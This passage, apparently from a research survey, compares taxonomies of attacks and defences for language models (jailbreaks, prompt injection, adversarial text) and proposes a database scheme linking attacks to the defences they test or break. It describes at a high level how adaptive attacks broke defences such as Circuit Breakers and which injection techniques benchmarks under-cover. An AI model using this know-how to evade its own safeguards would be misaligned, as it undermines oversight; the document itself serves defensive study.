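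Evaluation is also difficult. If a defence uses an output filter that resembles the judge scoring its answers, both may miss the same harmful answers, giving the defence a near-perfect score. Hosted models change without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Measuring the effect of poisoned training data properly would require training the same model with and without the poison, and a single training run of a large model can cost millions of dollars.

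### Four replies and how well they hold up

Rando and colleagues consider four views that are more hopeful than theirs. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security. On this view, small changes to images were always a simplification, and researchers could define equally artificial limits for jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues answer that a field that can't solve carefully limited problems has little hope of solving vaguer ones. That seems right as a warning, but it doesn't follow that the limited problem must come first. For example, an operator can stop an agent from sending emails without solving robustness to synonyms.

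Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to defend against than adversarial examples, because some outputs are wrong in every context. Circuit Breakers and similar methods rely on this assumption. Rando and colleagues point out that comparable ideas for detecting adversarial images eventually failed, and Nasr and colleagues later broke Circuit Breakers too.

Companies may also be able to make failures rare enough by combining several defences and keeping the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but they worry that outsiders can't test such systems properly and that serious flaws will go unnoticed. Luo and Han's tests show that combining guards can help without secrecy, though only against static attacks.

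The last view is that progress is already happening, because newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of ordinary attacks but see little improvement in the worst case. Ordinary and worst-case robustness can differ widely. For example, GPT-5 Mini resisted a fixed prompt injection every time, but an adaptive search usually succeeded against it.

Their pessimism fits prompt injection least well. They acknowledge that its goal is often clear, such as sending an unauthorised email, and that researchers can measure success directly in a simulated agent environment. They also say there is little hope of building LLM defences on principled foundations, but they consider only training, detectors and random changes to the input. Isolation designs do have such a foundation, as the proof by Garby and colleagues shows. Although CaMeL lost much of its usefulness, it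 also held up well in the tests by Ma and colleagues, which is still progress.

### Two reasons to publish an attack

Rando and colleagues distinguish two good reasons for research of this kind: showing a vulnerability that matters in the real world and advancing scientific understanding. They want researchers to state which reason applies and reviewers to judge each paper accordingly.

A loose definition of success can be good enough for showing a real vulnerability if the harm is clear and immediate, as when a team gets a deployed agent to leak private files. For scientific understanding, Rando and colleagues prefer narrow problems with exact rules, such as the limit on pixel changes in image research. These problems let researchers compare methods and build on earlier results, even if no real attacker would follow the rules.

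A paper that claims to show a real vulnerability should also help someone fix it. In cybersecurity, researchers usually report a flaw to the company responsible and give it time to act before they publish. Lent and colleagues found no statement that this had happened in any of the 80 papers they examined. Many of those papers studied older models such as BERT, for which it may be unclear whom to tell, and a weakness in a model may need expensive retraining rather than a quick patch. Even so, Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the developers 60 to 90 days before publication where possible. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI about a way to steal part of a model and published only after the company had responded.

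Many jailbreak papers may serve neither purpose. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando (2025) compares them to entries in the ImageNet competition, an image recognition contest, and says that they add little to the understanding of LLM security. The version on the ICLR Blogposts site advises researchers to avoid new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. It also reports the objection that people are poor judges of their own work and will tend to think that theirs is the paper worth writing. Reviewers would therefore have to help, for example by asking whether a new jailbreak exposes a new kind of weakness or only raises the success rate on models that other attacks had already broken.

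## How existing surveys classify attacks and defences

To count attack and defence papers, Zhang had to decide which papers belonged to which side. Surveys require similar decisions, and they classify the field by different criteria: what the attacker can see, how much of a text changes, how a defence works, or where in a system it acts. The choice of criteria determines which papers appear together, and sometimes whether a defence is listed as a defence.

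### Access, units of text and kinds of defence

Surveys of attacks on text models usually classify the attacks by the attacker's access to the model (white-box or black-box) and by the unit of text changed (characters, words, sentences or a mixture). The 2020 survey by Wei Emma Zhang and colleagues is a well-known example, and Goyal and colleagues use the same scheme to outline attacks in their survey of defences.

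The unit of text that an attack changes is easy to identify from its paper. It also helps a defender choose a defence, since a spelling corrector can undo typing errors but not synonym swaps. However, some attacks fit more than one category. Goyal and colleagues list TextBugger under both character-level and multi-level attacks, because it can either misspell a word or replace it. They also list HotFlip as multi-level, although they call it a character-level attack in the same sentence. They divide word-level attacks into those that use gradients, those that rank words by importance and those that replace words. TextFooler ranks words and then replaces them, but they list it only under ranking.

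Classifying attacks by the unit of text they change works best when an attack starts from a text whose correct label should stay the same. A jailbreak can replace the whole request, so we learn little about how the jailbreak works from the unit of text it changes.

Goyal and colleagues sort defences by how they work into adversarial training, perturbation control, certification and miscellaneous. Perturbation control includes finding and correcting altered inputs, as a spelling corrector does. The scheme is a reasonable guide to the literature of its time, but its groups overlap, because adversarial training is a way to train a model and certification is a way to prove something about it. Jia and colleagues' training with interval bounds, for example, fits both. Isolation designs such as CaMeL came later and would probably fall under miscellaneous, since they neither change the model nor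 correct its input.

### A table that two labels do not fit

*Robust Natural Language Processing*, the 2022 survey by Omar and colleagues, classifies attacks and defences in one scheme. The scheme follows the stages of a language-processing pipeline, in which software prepares the raw text, turns it into vectors and passes these to a model. However, not all of its main headings (techniques, embeddings, metrics, benchmarks, attacks and defences) are stages. Interval bound propagation appears both as a technique for making models robust and as a column in the table of metrics.

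The survey's table of techniques lists 35 studies, with separate columns for attack, defence and robustness. A study can have a tick in any of them.

| Ticks for attack and defence | Studies | Also ticked for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 9 | 0 |
| Defence only | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 11 | 3 |
| Neither | 11 | 11 |

Only 13 of the 35 studies are ticked as an attack or a defence but not both. The robustness column seems to work as a third category, because most studies ticked there have no other tick. The eleven studies marked as neither attack nor defence include some of the best-known defences, which a reader filtering the table for defences would miss. These defences include ASCC, RanMASK, Jia and colleagues' certified training, and the 2017 work by Madry and colleagues that made PGD the standard way to train robust image classifiers.

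Some of these gaps are inconsistencies that a more careful labeller could fix. Omar and colleagues tick defence for SAFER but not for RanMASK, although both rely on voting over randomly altered copies of the input. Ebrahimi and colleagues and Jin and colleagues each built an attack and used it in training, but the first paper has ticks for both attack and defence, while the second has one only for attack. Omar and colleagues praise Pruthi and colleagues in the text for combining an attack with a defence, but tick only defence in the table. They seem to have ticked everything that some papers did but only the main contribution of others.

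The access columns have similar problems. They list TextFooler and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues as black-box, but PWWS and the swarm attack by Zang and colleagues as white-box, even though all four need access only to the model's output scores.

ASCC is harder to classify. Dong and colleagues proposed it as a defence, but the survey discusses it among attack methods. This is understandable, because training with ASCC includes an attack on the model. PGD is likewise an attack when run against a finished model, and part of a defence when run inside a training loop. Whether such a procedure is an attack or a defence depends on its use, so a fixed label will be wrong in some cases.

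Three of the eleven studies are correctly classified as neither attacks nor defences, because they mainly test or analyse models. One of these is Robustness Gym, an evaluation toolkit. Of the other eight, six are methods for making models more robust and two are attacks. One of the attacks is presumably the 2017 work in which Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, an early defence.

Adding the missing ticks for those eight studies would change the totals from 20 attacks and 15 defences to 22 and 21. Attacks outnumber defences by a third in the original table, but the two would be almost equal after the correction. The sample was never meant for comparing the numbers of attacks and defences, but a small change in labelling could affect other counts of this kind in the same way.

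### One label or several

Two 2026 surveys of jailbreaks took opposite approaches to methods that fit several categories. Hong and colleagues give each method every label that applies. They built three linked taxonomies from 272 studies, using a language model for a first rough grouping. They then read the papers and assigned the labels by hand over several rounds. In describing this process, they give no measure of how often labellers agreed.

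Their first taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's access to the model, then by where they intervene and how they search. The second separates defences that detect an attack from those that try to neutralise it, then sorts both by where they act. The third lists weaknesses in the models, such as following instructions regardless of their source.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, put each method in only one category. They sort 34 attacks into seven groups by "dominant mechanism", such as human-designed strategies, the use of another LLM, or conversations over several turns. They describe the same principle for defences in the introduction, but sort the 20 defences by the stage at which each acts: before the model, in the system prompt, in fine-tuning, during generation or after it.

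The table shows how the two surveys file some of the same methods.

| Method | Hong and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Changes to the input | Filter on the output |
| Perplexity filter | Filter on the output | Filter on the input |
| Circuit Breakers | Direct changes to the model | Fine-tuning |
| GPTFuzzer (attack) | Heuristic search; written by an LLM | Template |
| TAP (attack) | Heuristic search; written by an LLM; several cooperating agents | Use of another LLM |

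The surveys assign opposite labels to SmoothLLM, and also to the perplexity filter, but for different reasons. SmoothLLM works on both the prompt and the responses, and each survey's label covers only one of these. Both labels for the perplexity filter are right, because Hong and colleagues classified the version they tested, which differs from the original. A classification therefore has to specify whether its labels describe a published idea or a particular implementation.

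If each method is filed only once, the group counts add up to the number of methods, and no method appears in both groups of a comparison. But the choice of each method's dominant mechanism can affect the results. In Hong and colleagues' experiments on open-weight models, for example, the apparent advantage of attacks written by LLMs depended on GPTFuzzer. Under Xu and colleagues' scheme, GPTFuzzer would not have been in that group.

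Xu and colleagues recover some of the lost detail by adding columns. For attacks, these record the access required, whether the attacker needs feedback from the model, and how varied the prompts are. For defences, they include cost and whether the method transfers to other models. Readers can use these columns to find combinations that the main label doesn't show. But the seven main groups still mix different kinds of category. For example, the multi-turn category describes an attack's form, not how its text is produced, so an LLM may well write each turn.

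Giving each method several labels shows which categories it combines. Of the 20 attacks that Hong and colleagues tested, 16 have more than one label from the attack taxonomy, and the average is two. However, much of this overlap comes from one broad label for attacks that exploit a model's behaviour, which applies to 11 of the 16 black-box attacks. Without it, only nine of the 20 attacks would have several labels. The label is too common to distinguish attacks well, and it partly repeats the taxonomy of weaknesses.

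Allowing several labels also doesn't ensure that labellers will use them. In this scheme, SmoothLLM has only one label, and JailGuard, which works in a similar way, has two others. Someone using SmoothLLM's label to find similar defences would therefore miss JailGuard, one of the most similar.

The three taxonomies connect attacks to weaknesses more fully than they connect defences to weaknesses. Hong and colleagues list the weaknesses that each tested attack plausibly exploits, which could help predict when a defence against one attack will fail against another. Their table of defences has no column for weaknesses. They also warn that listing a weakness beside an attack does not show that the attack works because of it.

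### Auditing benchmarks with a matrix

A classification can also show what researchers fail to test. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used one to check how well public benchmarks cover the known range of attacks. They started from 932 papers published between 2023 and mid-2026 and had an LLM extract every mention of an attack that works through a deployed model's inputs.

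The researchers collected 6,366 mentions of attacks and reduced them to 2,521 distinct attacks by merging different names for the same thing. For example, one gradient-based jailbreak, GCG, had 29 names across 376 papers. Their classification has 507 types of attack. They added 106 of these types, which no paper in the collection mentioned, by reasoning about possible threats.

Each attack type belongs to one cell of a matrix with four rows and six columns. The rows are the attacker's goals: producing harmful outputs, controlling a system or its tools, obtaining private information, and disrupting the service. The columns are the layers of defence that an attack bypasses, such as input filters or the model's trained refusals.

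Two people independently coded 115 attacks and chose the same cell for 86.1% of them. Their agreement on the exact type had a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A second LLM reclassified 200 attacks and chose the same row as the first LLM for 94.5% of them and the same cell for 80.5%. The targets therefore seem clearer than the layers of defence.

Iyer and colleagues found that three major benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together cover at most 6 of the 24 cells. None covers disruption of service or attacks on a model's internals, and three more benchmarks added no cells. Iyer and colleagues claim that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but their table places InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells, and only HarmBench shares no cells with the other two.

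The 25% figure gives every cell equal weight, whether it holds one type of attack or 125. The covered cells hold about 80% of all attack types, but this second figure gives more weight to popular research topics, which have more types, and a neglected threat could still be serious. Together, the two figures suggest that benchmarks cover the most-studied attacks fairly well but leave out whole kinds of threat.

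One of the six covered cells, for injected instructions that steal information, contains no types, even though InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test for this attack. This is presumably because each type gets only one target, and an attack that steals data by making an agent use its tools counts as taking control of a system. A benchmark can cover several cells. Leaving out the five empty cells barely changes the share covered, which becomes 5 of 19, or 26%, but filing each type only once can make a well-known threat appear to be missing from the taxonomy.

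### PIAtlas and the construction of prompt injections

*SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, October 2026) classifies only prompt injections, including those a user types directly. It sorts them by how the attacker builds the text, not by how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants or how the attacker found the wording. Its six classes, which contain 34 techniques, correspond to the parts of an injection that an attacker can change without changing the request. An injection can belong to several classes.

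The researchers collected 444,498 attack instructions from 20 public datasets and had an LLM label 8,663 of them. The labelled set consists of 4,663 benchmark templates and a sample of 4,000 instructions from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked an email assistant that had working defences. The table shows the share of labelled instructions in each class. The middle column leaves out ASB, a benchmark that supplied 2,000 of the templates. The figures in that column are approximate because they were calculated from rounded percentages.

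| What the attacker changes | All benchmarks | Without ASB | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| The apparent source of the text | 35% | 32% | 76% |
| How easily the text can be read or checked | 5% | 9% | 69% |
| The reason to comply | 29% | 52% | 67% |
| The situation or role | 14% | 24% | 4% |
| The form of the response | 8% | 15% | 12% |

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers facing a live defence prefer methods that benchmarks under-represent. Their conclusion is convincing for two methods, disguising the source of a text and making the text harder to inspect, because those gaps are large whether or not ASB is included. It is less convincing for giving the model a reason to comply, because most of that gap comes from ASB, which has no templates that do this. The competition was also a single event with one kind of assistant.

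To check the labels, the first author classified 300 injections without seeing the LLM's answers. The two sets of labels matched with an F1 score of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is a perfect match and both missing and extra labels lower the score. Some agreement is easy to reach because almost every injection belongs to the first class. On the benchmark templates, a labeller who assigned only that class every time would score about 0.68. The LLM did much better, but it was compared with only one person, who had also helped to design the scheme. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether two independent people would agree, and its scores aren't comparable with the kappa of 0.70 from the matrix.

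Four benchmarks commonly used to test defences for agents each cover between two and four of the six classes. AgentDojo covers four and InjecAgent two, although the matrix places both in the same cells. How broad a benchmark's coverage looks therefore depends on what the classification scheme sorts by.

Damianakis and Psounis also compared their classes with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that required a seventh class. This support is weaker than it seems, because any instruction that fits no other class automatically goes into the first, so very little could fall outside the scheme. In addition, 709 of the categories concerned things that PIAtlas deliberately excludes.

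Some of those exclusions matter in practice. None of the 13 real incidents that Damianakis and Psounis examined needed more than three classes, but in many of them the important part was how the attacker delivered or hid the text. PIAtlas would give the same label to a plain instruction in a visible email and one hidden in a web page, although a defender may need different measures to stop them.

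Both schemes refer to defences but classify only attacks. Iyer and colleagues name the layer that each attack bypasses, and Damianakis and Psounis suggest a kind of defence for each class. Neither scheme has entries for particular defences, such as CaMeL or Meta SecAlign, so neither can show which attacks a defence has been tested against or which ones its developers used in training.

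## What a single classification of both sides must record

A classification that covers both attacks and defences needs fields that apply to either, and a way to link each defence to the attacks used to test it or supply its training data. Most of the fields proposed here appear in earlier schemes, but the combination is this report's own, and nobody has tried it on a large set of papers.

Each record covers one method, because a paper can contain several. The paper by Jin and colleagues contains the TextFooler attack and a version of BERT retrained to resist it. Pruthi and colleagues built a misspelling attack and a word recogniser that corrects misspellings.

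### Seven fields

The classification's first field must record the property at stake. For example, a text classifier should keep its label when only the wording changes, a chatbot should never produce certain outputs, and an agent should stay faithful to its user's task. Success rates for different properties aren't comparable, because a similarity limit decides whether a synonym swap counts as a success but is irrelevant to a jailbreak. The field records the property rather than the attacker's goal because the attacker tries to violate the same property that the defender tries to protect. A wider scheme would also need values such as privacy and availability, to cover attackers who extract training data or slow a service down.

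A classification should describe an attacker's access in more detail than "white-box" or "black-box". *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's official taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), includes knowledge of the defence in its definition of a white-box attacker. A classification should record that knowledge separately, because an attacker can study a published defence without having the model's weights. For example, the automated search by Nasr and colleagues did better against MELON, a defence for agents, when it had MELON's paper and code.

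Some attackers have no access to the target but can develop the attack on a similar model. Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to alter film reviews until BERT misclassified every one, then tested two older networks on them. These still labelled 84% and 85% of the reviews correctly. On altered sentence pairs, two other networks were right only 58% and 55% of the time. The record should therefore name both the target and the model used to develop the attack.

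Defenders also differ in their access to the model. Xu and colleagues distinguish black-box defenders, who can only filter or change its inputs and outputs, from white-box defenders, who can retrain it or monitor its internal state.

The perturbation set needs its own field because, as Morris and colleagues showed, most of TextFooler's success depended on loose limits on substitute words. The field should also record any check that the allowed changes are fair. Pruthi and colleagues, for example, allowed edits only to the inner letters of words with at least four letters. In their human check, people correctly identified the sentiment of 48 of 50 altered reviews that had fooled the classifier, and of 49 of 50 unaltered ones. For a jailbreak, the set may be any text. For a prompt injection, it is whatever the attacker can write in the sources under their control.

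The classification needs a search field because two experiments can allow the same changes but search for them differently. Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT on random typos of the kinds their attacker could make. When the attacker then chose the most damaging single typo, BERT's accuracy was 41.0%, compared with 45.8% without this training. The search field also needs a value for work done by hand. Vassilev and colleagues describe 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images, rather than an optimisation algorithm.

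The budget should include both the query limit and the number of queries the attacker used. Li and colleagues treat a high number of queries as a sign of robustness, but this measure can rank defences differently from the success rate. On IMDB reviews, TextFooler used an average of 1,702 queries against SAFER and 1,026 against FreeLB++, yet it succeeded in 57.8% of attacks on SAFER and 51.0% of those on FreeLB++.

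The fifth field records whether the method intervenes in the data, training, input, internal state, output or surrounding system. The same values apply to attacks and defences. For example, poisoning training data and screening it are both interventions in the data. A method can have more than one value. SmoothLLM is recorded under both input and output because it works on the prompt and the responses.

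For a defence, the scheme also records the type of assurance offered, which may be a static test, an adaptive test, a full search, a proof or a restriction by design. Static and adaptive tests need separate values because a defence such as Meta SecAlign can do well in the first and fail the second. The record should also specify whether a static test replayed saved texts or reran an unchanged search on the defended model. Full search describes the check by Pruthi and colleagues, who tried every allowed single edit. It establishes whether any allowed edit succeeds on the sentences tested, but is rarely possible with larger perturbation sets. For a proof, the record should include its scope, since SAFER's proof covers only the listed synonyms.

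The last field should list the measurement settings, including the model version, the dataset, the number of texts, how a defence combines several outputs, the judge, and what the judge reads. Xu and colleagues give the judge the original request rather than the attacker's rewritten version, which may differ too much from the original to show what the attacker wanted. This choice can decide the result, as Hong and colleagues found when they had one classifier score the same responses with each version of the request.

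Software can record most of these settings automatically. Hong and colleagues released 166,200 responses to harmful requests along with the settings, judges' labels and query counts. A defence's record should also contain how much it reduces ordinary performance. Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy and robustness together, because a new defence that improves one but worsens the other is not clearly better than the old one.

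### Typed links between methods

Most schemes have no field for the relations between methods. Five types of link would cover most of the interactions between attacks and defences described so far:

- *Supplies training data for* connects an attack to a defence trained on its examples.
- *Is used to test* connects an attack or a benchmark to a defence.
- *Breaks* connects an attack to a defence whose claim it refutes.
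- *Repairs* connects a new defence to the broken one it replaces.
- *Assumes the same synonyms as* connects a defence to an attack that draws on the same word list.

The first four have a direction, while the last works both ways.

Two separate lists would show TextFooler as an attack, and augmentation and FreeLB++ as defences, but not how the attack is used with each defence. TextFooler both supplies training data for the augmented BERT and is used to test it. It is also used to test FreeLB++ but supplies none of its training data, because FreeLB++ trains on changes to word vectors that it computes from gradients.

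A defence's results should be read differently if it was trained on examples from the attack used to test it. Adding TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data made BERT harder for TextFooler to fool. On sentence pairs, accuracy under attack rose from 4.0% to 8.3%, and on film reviews the attack had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%. Because the added examples came from TextFooler, these gains may not carry over to other attacks. FreeLB++ resisted TextFooler without training on its examples.

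If each link is stored as a triple (a, r, b), where r is the type of link from method a to method b, a program can search for such cases. It could find every defence d for which the only test link is

(a, is used to test, d)

and the same attack a also appears in

(a, supplies training data for, d)

These defences would be worth testing against a different attack. A similar search could find defences that only their own developers have tested, if each link also records who ran the experiment.

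The classification should attach results to the link between an attack and a defence, because the same pair can produce several results. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on news items ranged from 31.8% to 78.6%, depending on the synonym lists and on how SAFER combined its outputs. A single number in SAFER's record would hide these differences.

"Breaks" needs a strict definition because it involves a judgement. An attack breaks a defence if it stays within the defender's stated threat model and shows that the claimed protection is absent. Otherwise, the classification should record the link as "is used to test", along with the success rate. For example, Spotlighting weakened the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues on GPT-5 Mini but did not stop it. Whether that counts as a break depends on the protection claimed for Spotlighting.

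Most possible links between attacks and defences will be missing, because there are far more pairs than entries. Hong and colleagues tested 20 attacks and nine defences, which would take 29 entries but form 180 pairs. A missing link means only that nobody has recorded a test of that pair. The five types of link are also incomplete. Li and colleagues made FreeLB++ by removing a limit from FreeLB. Nobody had broken FreeLB in the strict sense, so "modifies" would be a useful sixth type.

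### Five works in the scheme

The table classifies TextFooler, the misspelling work by Pruthi and colleagues, the interval-bound training by Jia and colleagues, SAFER by Ye and colleagues, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues. Each paper has one column to save space, but a full database would split some papers into several records. The attacker's access and the defender's access are in separate rows.

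| Field | TextFooler | Misspellings and word recogniser | Interval-bound training | SAFER | Adaptive attacks on 12 defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Fixed label | Fixed label | Fixed label | Fixed label | Forbidden output; faithful task |
| Attacker's access | Scores; original target had no defence | Labels for one edit, scores for two | Any | Any | From outputs to weights; knowledge of defence varies |
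| Defender's access | Does not apply | Input text | Weights | Predictions on altered copies | Varies by defence |
| Perturbation set | Up to 50 substitutes per word, with similarity limits | One or two letter edits inside words | Listed synonyms | Listed synonyms, up to a set number of words | Any prompt, or outside text the attacker controls |
| Search and budget | Ranked greedy; 166 queries on average for short reviews | Full search for one edit, greedy for two | None needed for the proof | None needed for the proof | Gradients, trained attacker, evolutionary search, people; budgets vary |
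| Intervention | Input | Input | Training | Input and output | Input, including outside data |
| Assurance | Does not apply | Full search for one edit | Proof for listed synonyms | Proof with high confidence for listed synonyms | Adaptive test of others' defences |
| Measurement | 1,000 texts per dataset; people checked 200 altered texts | Review sentences and paraphrase pairs; people checked 100 reviews | 1,000 IMDB reviews; certified accuracy | IMDB reviews; certified accuracy by voting | Mostly original benchmarks; successes checked by hand |
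| Links | Supplies data for and tests retrained BERT; tests SAFER and FreeLB++ | Attack tests the recogniser | Tested by a genetic attack | Tested by TextFooler, with and without the same synonyms | Breaks RPO, Circuit Breakers and Meta SecAlign |

Interval-bound training and SAFER have similar entries in several rows, since both offer a proof that covers listed synonyms, but they differ in what the defender needs. Li and colleagues mark interval-bound methods as tied to particular network designs, while SAFER works with any classifier. Their overview of defences includes the interval-bound methods, but their experiments on BERT do not. A database would therefore link those experiments to SAFER but not to interval-bound training. With separate lists of attacks and defences, a reader could easily assume that the experiments covered both methods.

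The last column contains "varies" several times because the paper combines four kinds of attacker and 12 defences. Recording each kind of attacker separately, with a link to each defence it attacked, would give exact values. This would take fewer than 48 links, because Nasr and colleagues did not run every combination.

### Hard cases

A benchmark needs its own kind of record because it is neither an attack nor a defence. AgentDojo, for example, supplies tasks for a software agent and places where an attacker can insert text. Its record has a property, a perturbation set, measurement settings and test links to defences. The attacks that come with it should have separate records, because otherwise a new and stronger attack run on the same tasks would appear to be the same test.

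TextAttack and PGD can each be used both to attack a model and to train one. The scheme has no field for "attack" or "defence", so it doesn't have to assign either method to one side. This avoids the problem in the survey by Omar and colleagues, whose table had to mark such methods as attack, defence or both. PGD has a test link to a finished model it is used to attack, and a training link to a model trained on its altered inputs. TextAttack is a library, so each attack in it needs a separate record. Readers who want separate lists of attacks and defences can produce them from the links.

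A detector protects another model, but it is also a classifier, with labels such as "attack" and "ordinary", so an attacker can look for inputs that it labels wrongly. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner got past ten detectors of adversarial examples, and that Tramèr later showed that detecting such examples is as hard as classifying them robustly. The record for a detector therefore needs two properties, the detector's own fixed label and whatever it protects. An injection that gets past the detector but fails to divert the agent it protects violates only the first.

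The links for JBShield would show that Derya and Sunar's attack breaks it, their new detector repairs it, and their next attack tests the new detector. Because the same two people did all three, the links would also show that no one else had yet tested the repair.

Studies of natural shift, such as Miller and colleagues' work on new SQuAD test sets, have no attacker. The property is still that the model should answer correctly, and the measurement settings are ordinary. But access, search and budget don't apply, and the perturbation set is a new sample of texts rather than altered versions of old ones. The scheme must distinguish "does not apply" from "not reported", since an attack paper that doesn't report its query budget omits important information. It must also distinguish average accuracy from worst-case accuracy. With these values, a database could show which defences against attacks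 had also been tested on natural shift. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures without an attacker from their taxonomy.

### How NIST links attacks to mitigations

NIST's taxonomy is the closest official comparison, though it covers far more than language. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They describe defences, which they call mitigations, under each class of attack. For evasion, the class that includes adversarial examples, they describe adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification.

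NIST's 2025 edition added what it calls "an index of attacks and mitigations". Vassilev (2025) explains in the slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* that the index allows precise references to both and could support a future software interface. But only attack classes have identifiers. Evasion is NISTAML.022 and indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015, while adversarial training, a mitigation, has no number.

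Without identifiers for mitigations, it is hard to look up a defence and find every attack it might address. For example, a reader has to search the text to find that randomized smoothing, or a method based on it, appears under evasion, two kinds of data poisoning and direct prompting. The section on indirect prompt injection also refers back to the defences against direct prompting and says that many of them can be adapted.

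The links in the taxonomy mostly connect whole classes, such as evasion and adversarial training. Some passages contain more specific links. For example, Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 defences, and an attack by Carlini and Wagner worked against defensive distillation. These links belong in a "breaks" field, because a program can't easily retrieve them from prose. Benchmarks and testing tools have their own short section, also without identifiers.

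The index is inconsistent. Indirect prompt injection has the same number under three attacker goals, but model poisoning has three numbers. Two numbers for attacks on availability, NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, appear in the main text but not in the index. On its web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST also notes an error on the page where the index begins and promises to correct it in a future revision.

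Unlike the scheme proposed here, the NIST taxonomy covers privacy and supply chains, includes a glossary, and has an institution to maintain it. A record in the proposed scheme could include the NIST number for the class of attack, while links between individual methods would add the detail that the taxonomy lacks.

### Causes, effort and ageing

One objection is that labels don't show why a method works. Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways for the word recogniser to handle words it could not identify. All three versions would have the same values in the fields that describe the method, yet they did not protect BERT equally well.

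The explanation required a new measurement. Suppose an attacker can make n altered versions of a sentence, and after correction these produce u different inputs for the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues define the recogniser's sensitivity as the average of u/n over many sentences:

sensitivity = E[u / n]

A low value means the attacker has fewer distinct inputs to try. The table gives the results for BERT, with accuracy measured under the most damaging single edit.

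| Treatment of unknown words | Words recognised wrongly | Sensitivity | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave unchanged | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% |
| Use a second recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% |

The version that protected BERT best also had the lowest sensitivity. With three versions, this pattern is only suggestive, but no set of labels would have revealed it. A classification can help someone find methods that differ in only one field, but finding the cause still takes an experiment that holds everything else constant.

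A more practical objection is the amount of work involved. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. If coding a paper took 20 minutes, one person would need about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. Only some of those papers are about language, but having a second person code each paper would double the hours.

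More fields also create more chances to disagree. If two people agreed on each field 90% of the time, independently, they would agree on all seven for only 48% of records. Most searches use only one or two fields, though, and agreement on two would be 81%. Some fields will be less reliable than others. Iyer and colleagues found that two language models agreed on an attack's target more often than they agreed on both the target and the defence layer it bypassed. "Breaks" and "adaptive" are likely to produce similar disagreement. A trial should measure agreement separately for each field and type of link before anyone relies on counts from the database.

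Researchers could reduce the work of classification by filling in the fields when they publish, since they already know their query limits and synonym lists. Someone else should check the assurance field, because researchers may describe their own tests too generously. If this is still too much work, the most useful fields to keep are property, access, perturbation set, assurance and test links, because without them a reader can't tell what a defence resisted.

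Categories also go out of date. NIST plans to update its taxonomy every year, but its page for the March 2025 edition listed no successor in early December 2026. NIST's own descriptions of that edition also differ. The announcement lists evasion, poisoning, privacy and misuse attacks for generative AI, while the document's introduction lists poisoning, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection.

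Separate fields are easier to update than a single tree of categories, because a new point of intervention needs only one new value. Old records should keep their original values and dates, so that a change of terminology doesn't look like a change in the research. Links between named methods should stay valid longer than categories, since TextFooler was used to test FreeLB++ however later surveys classify them. But each link should record which version of the defence was tested, because a developer may fix a weakness without changing the name.
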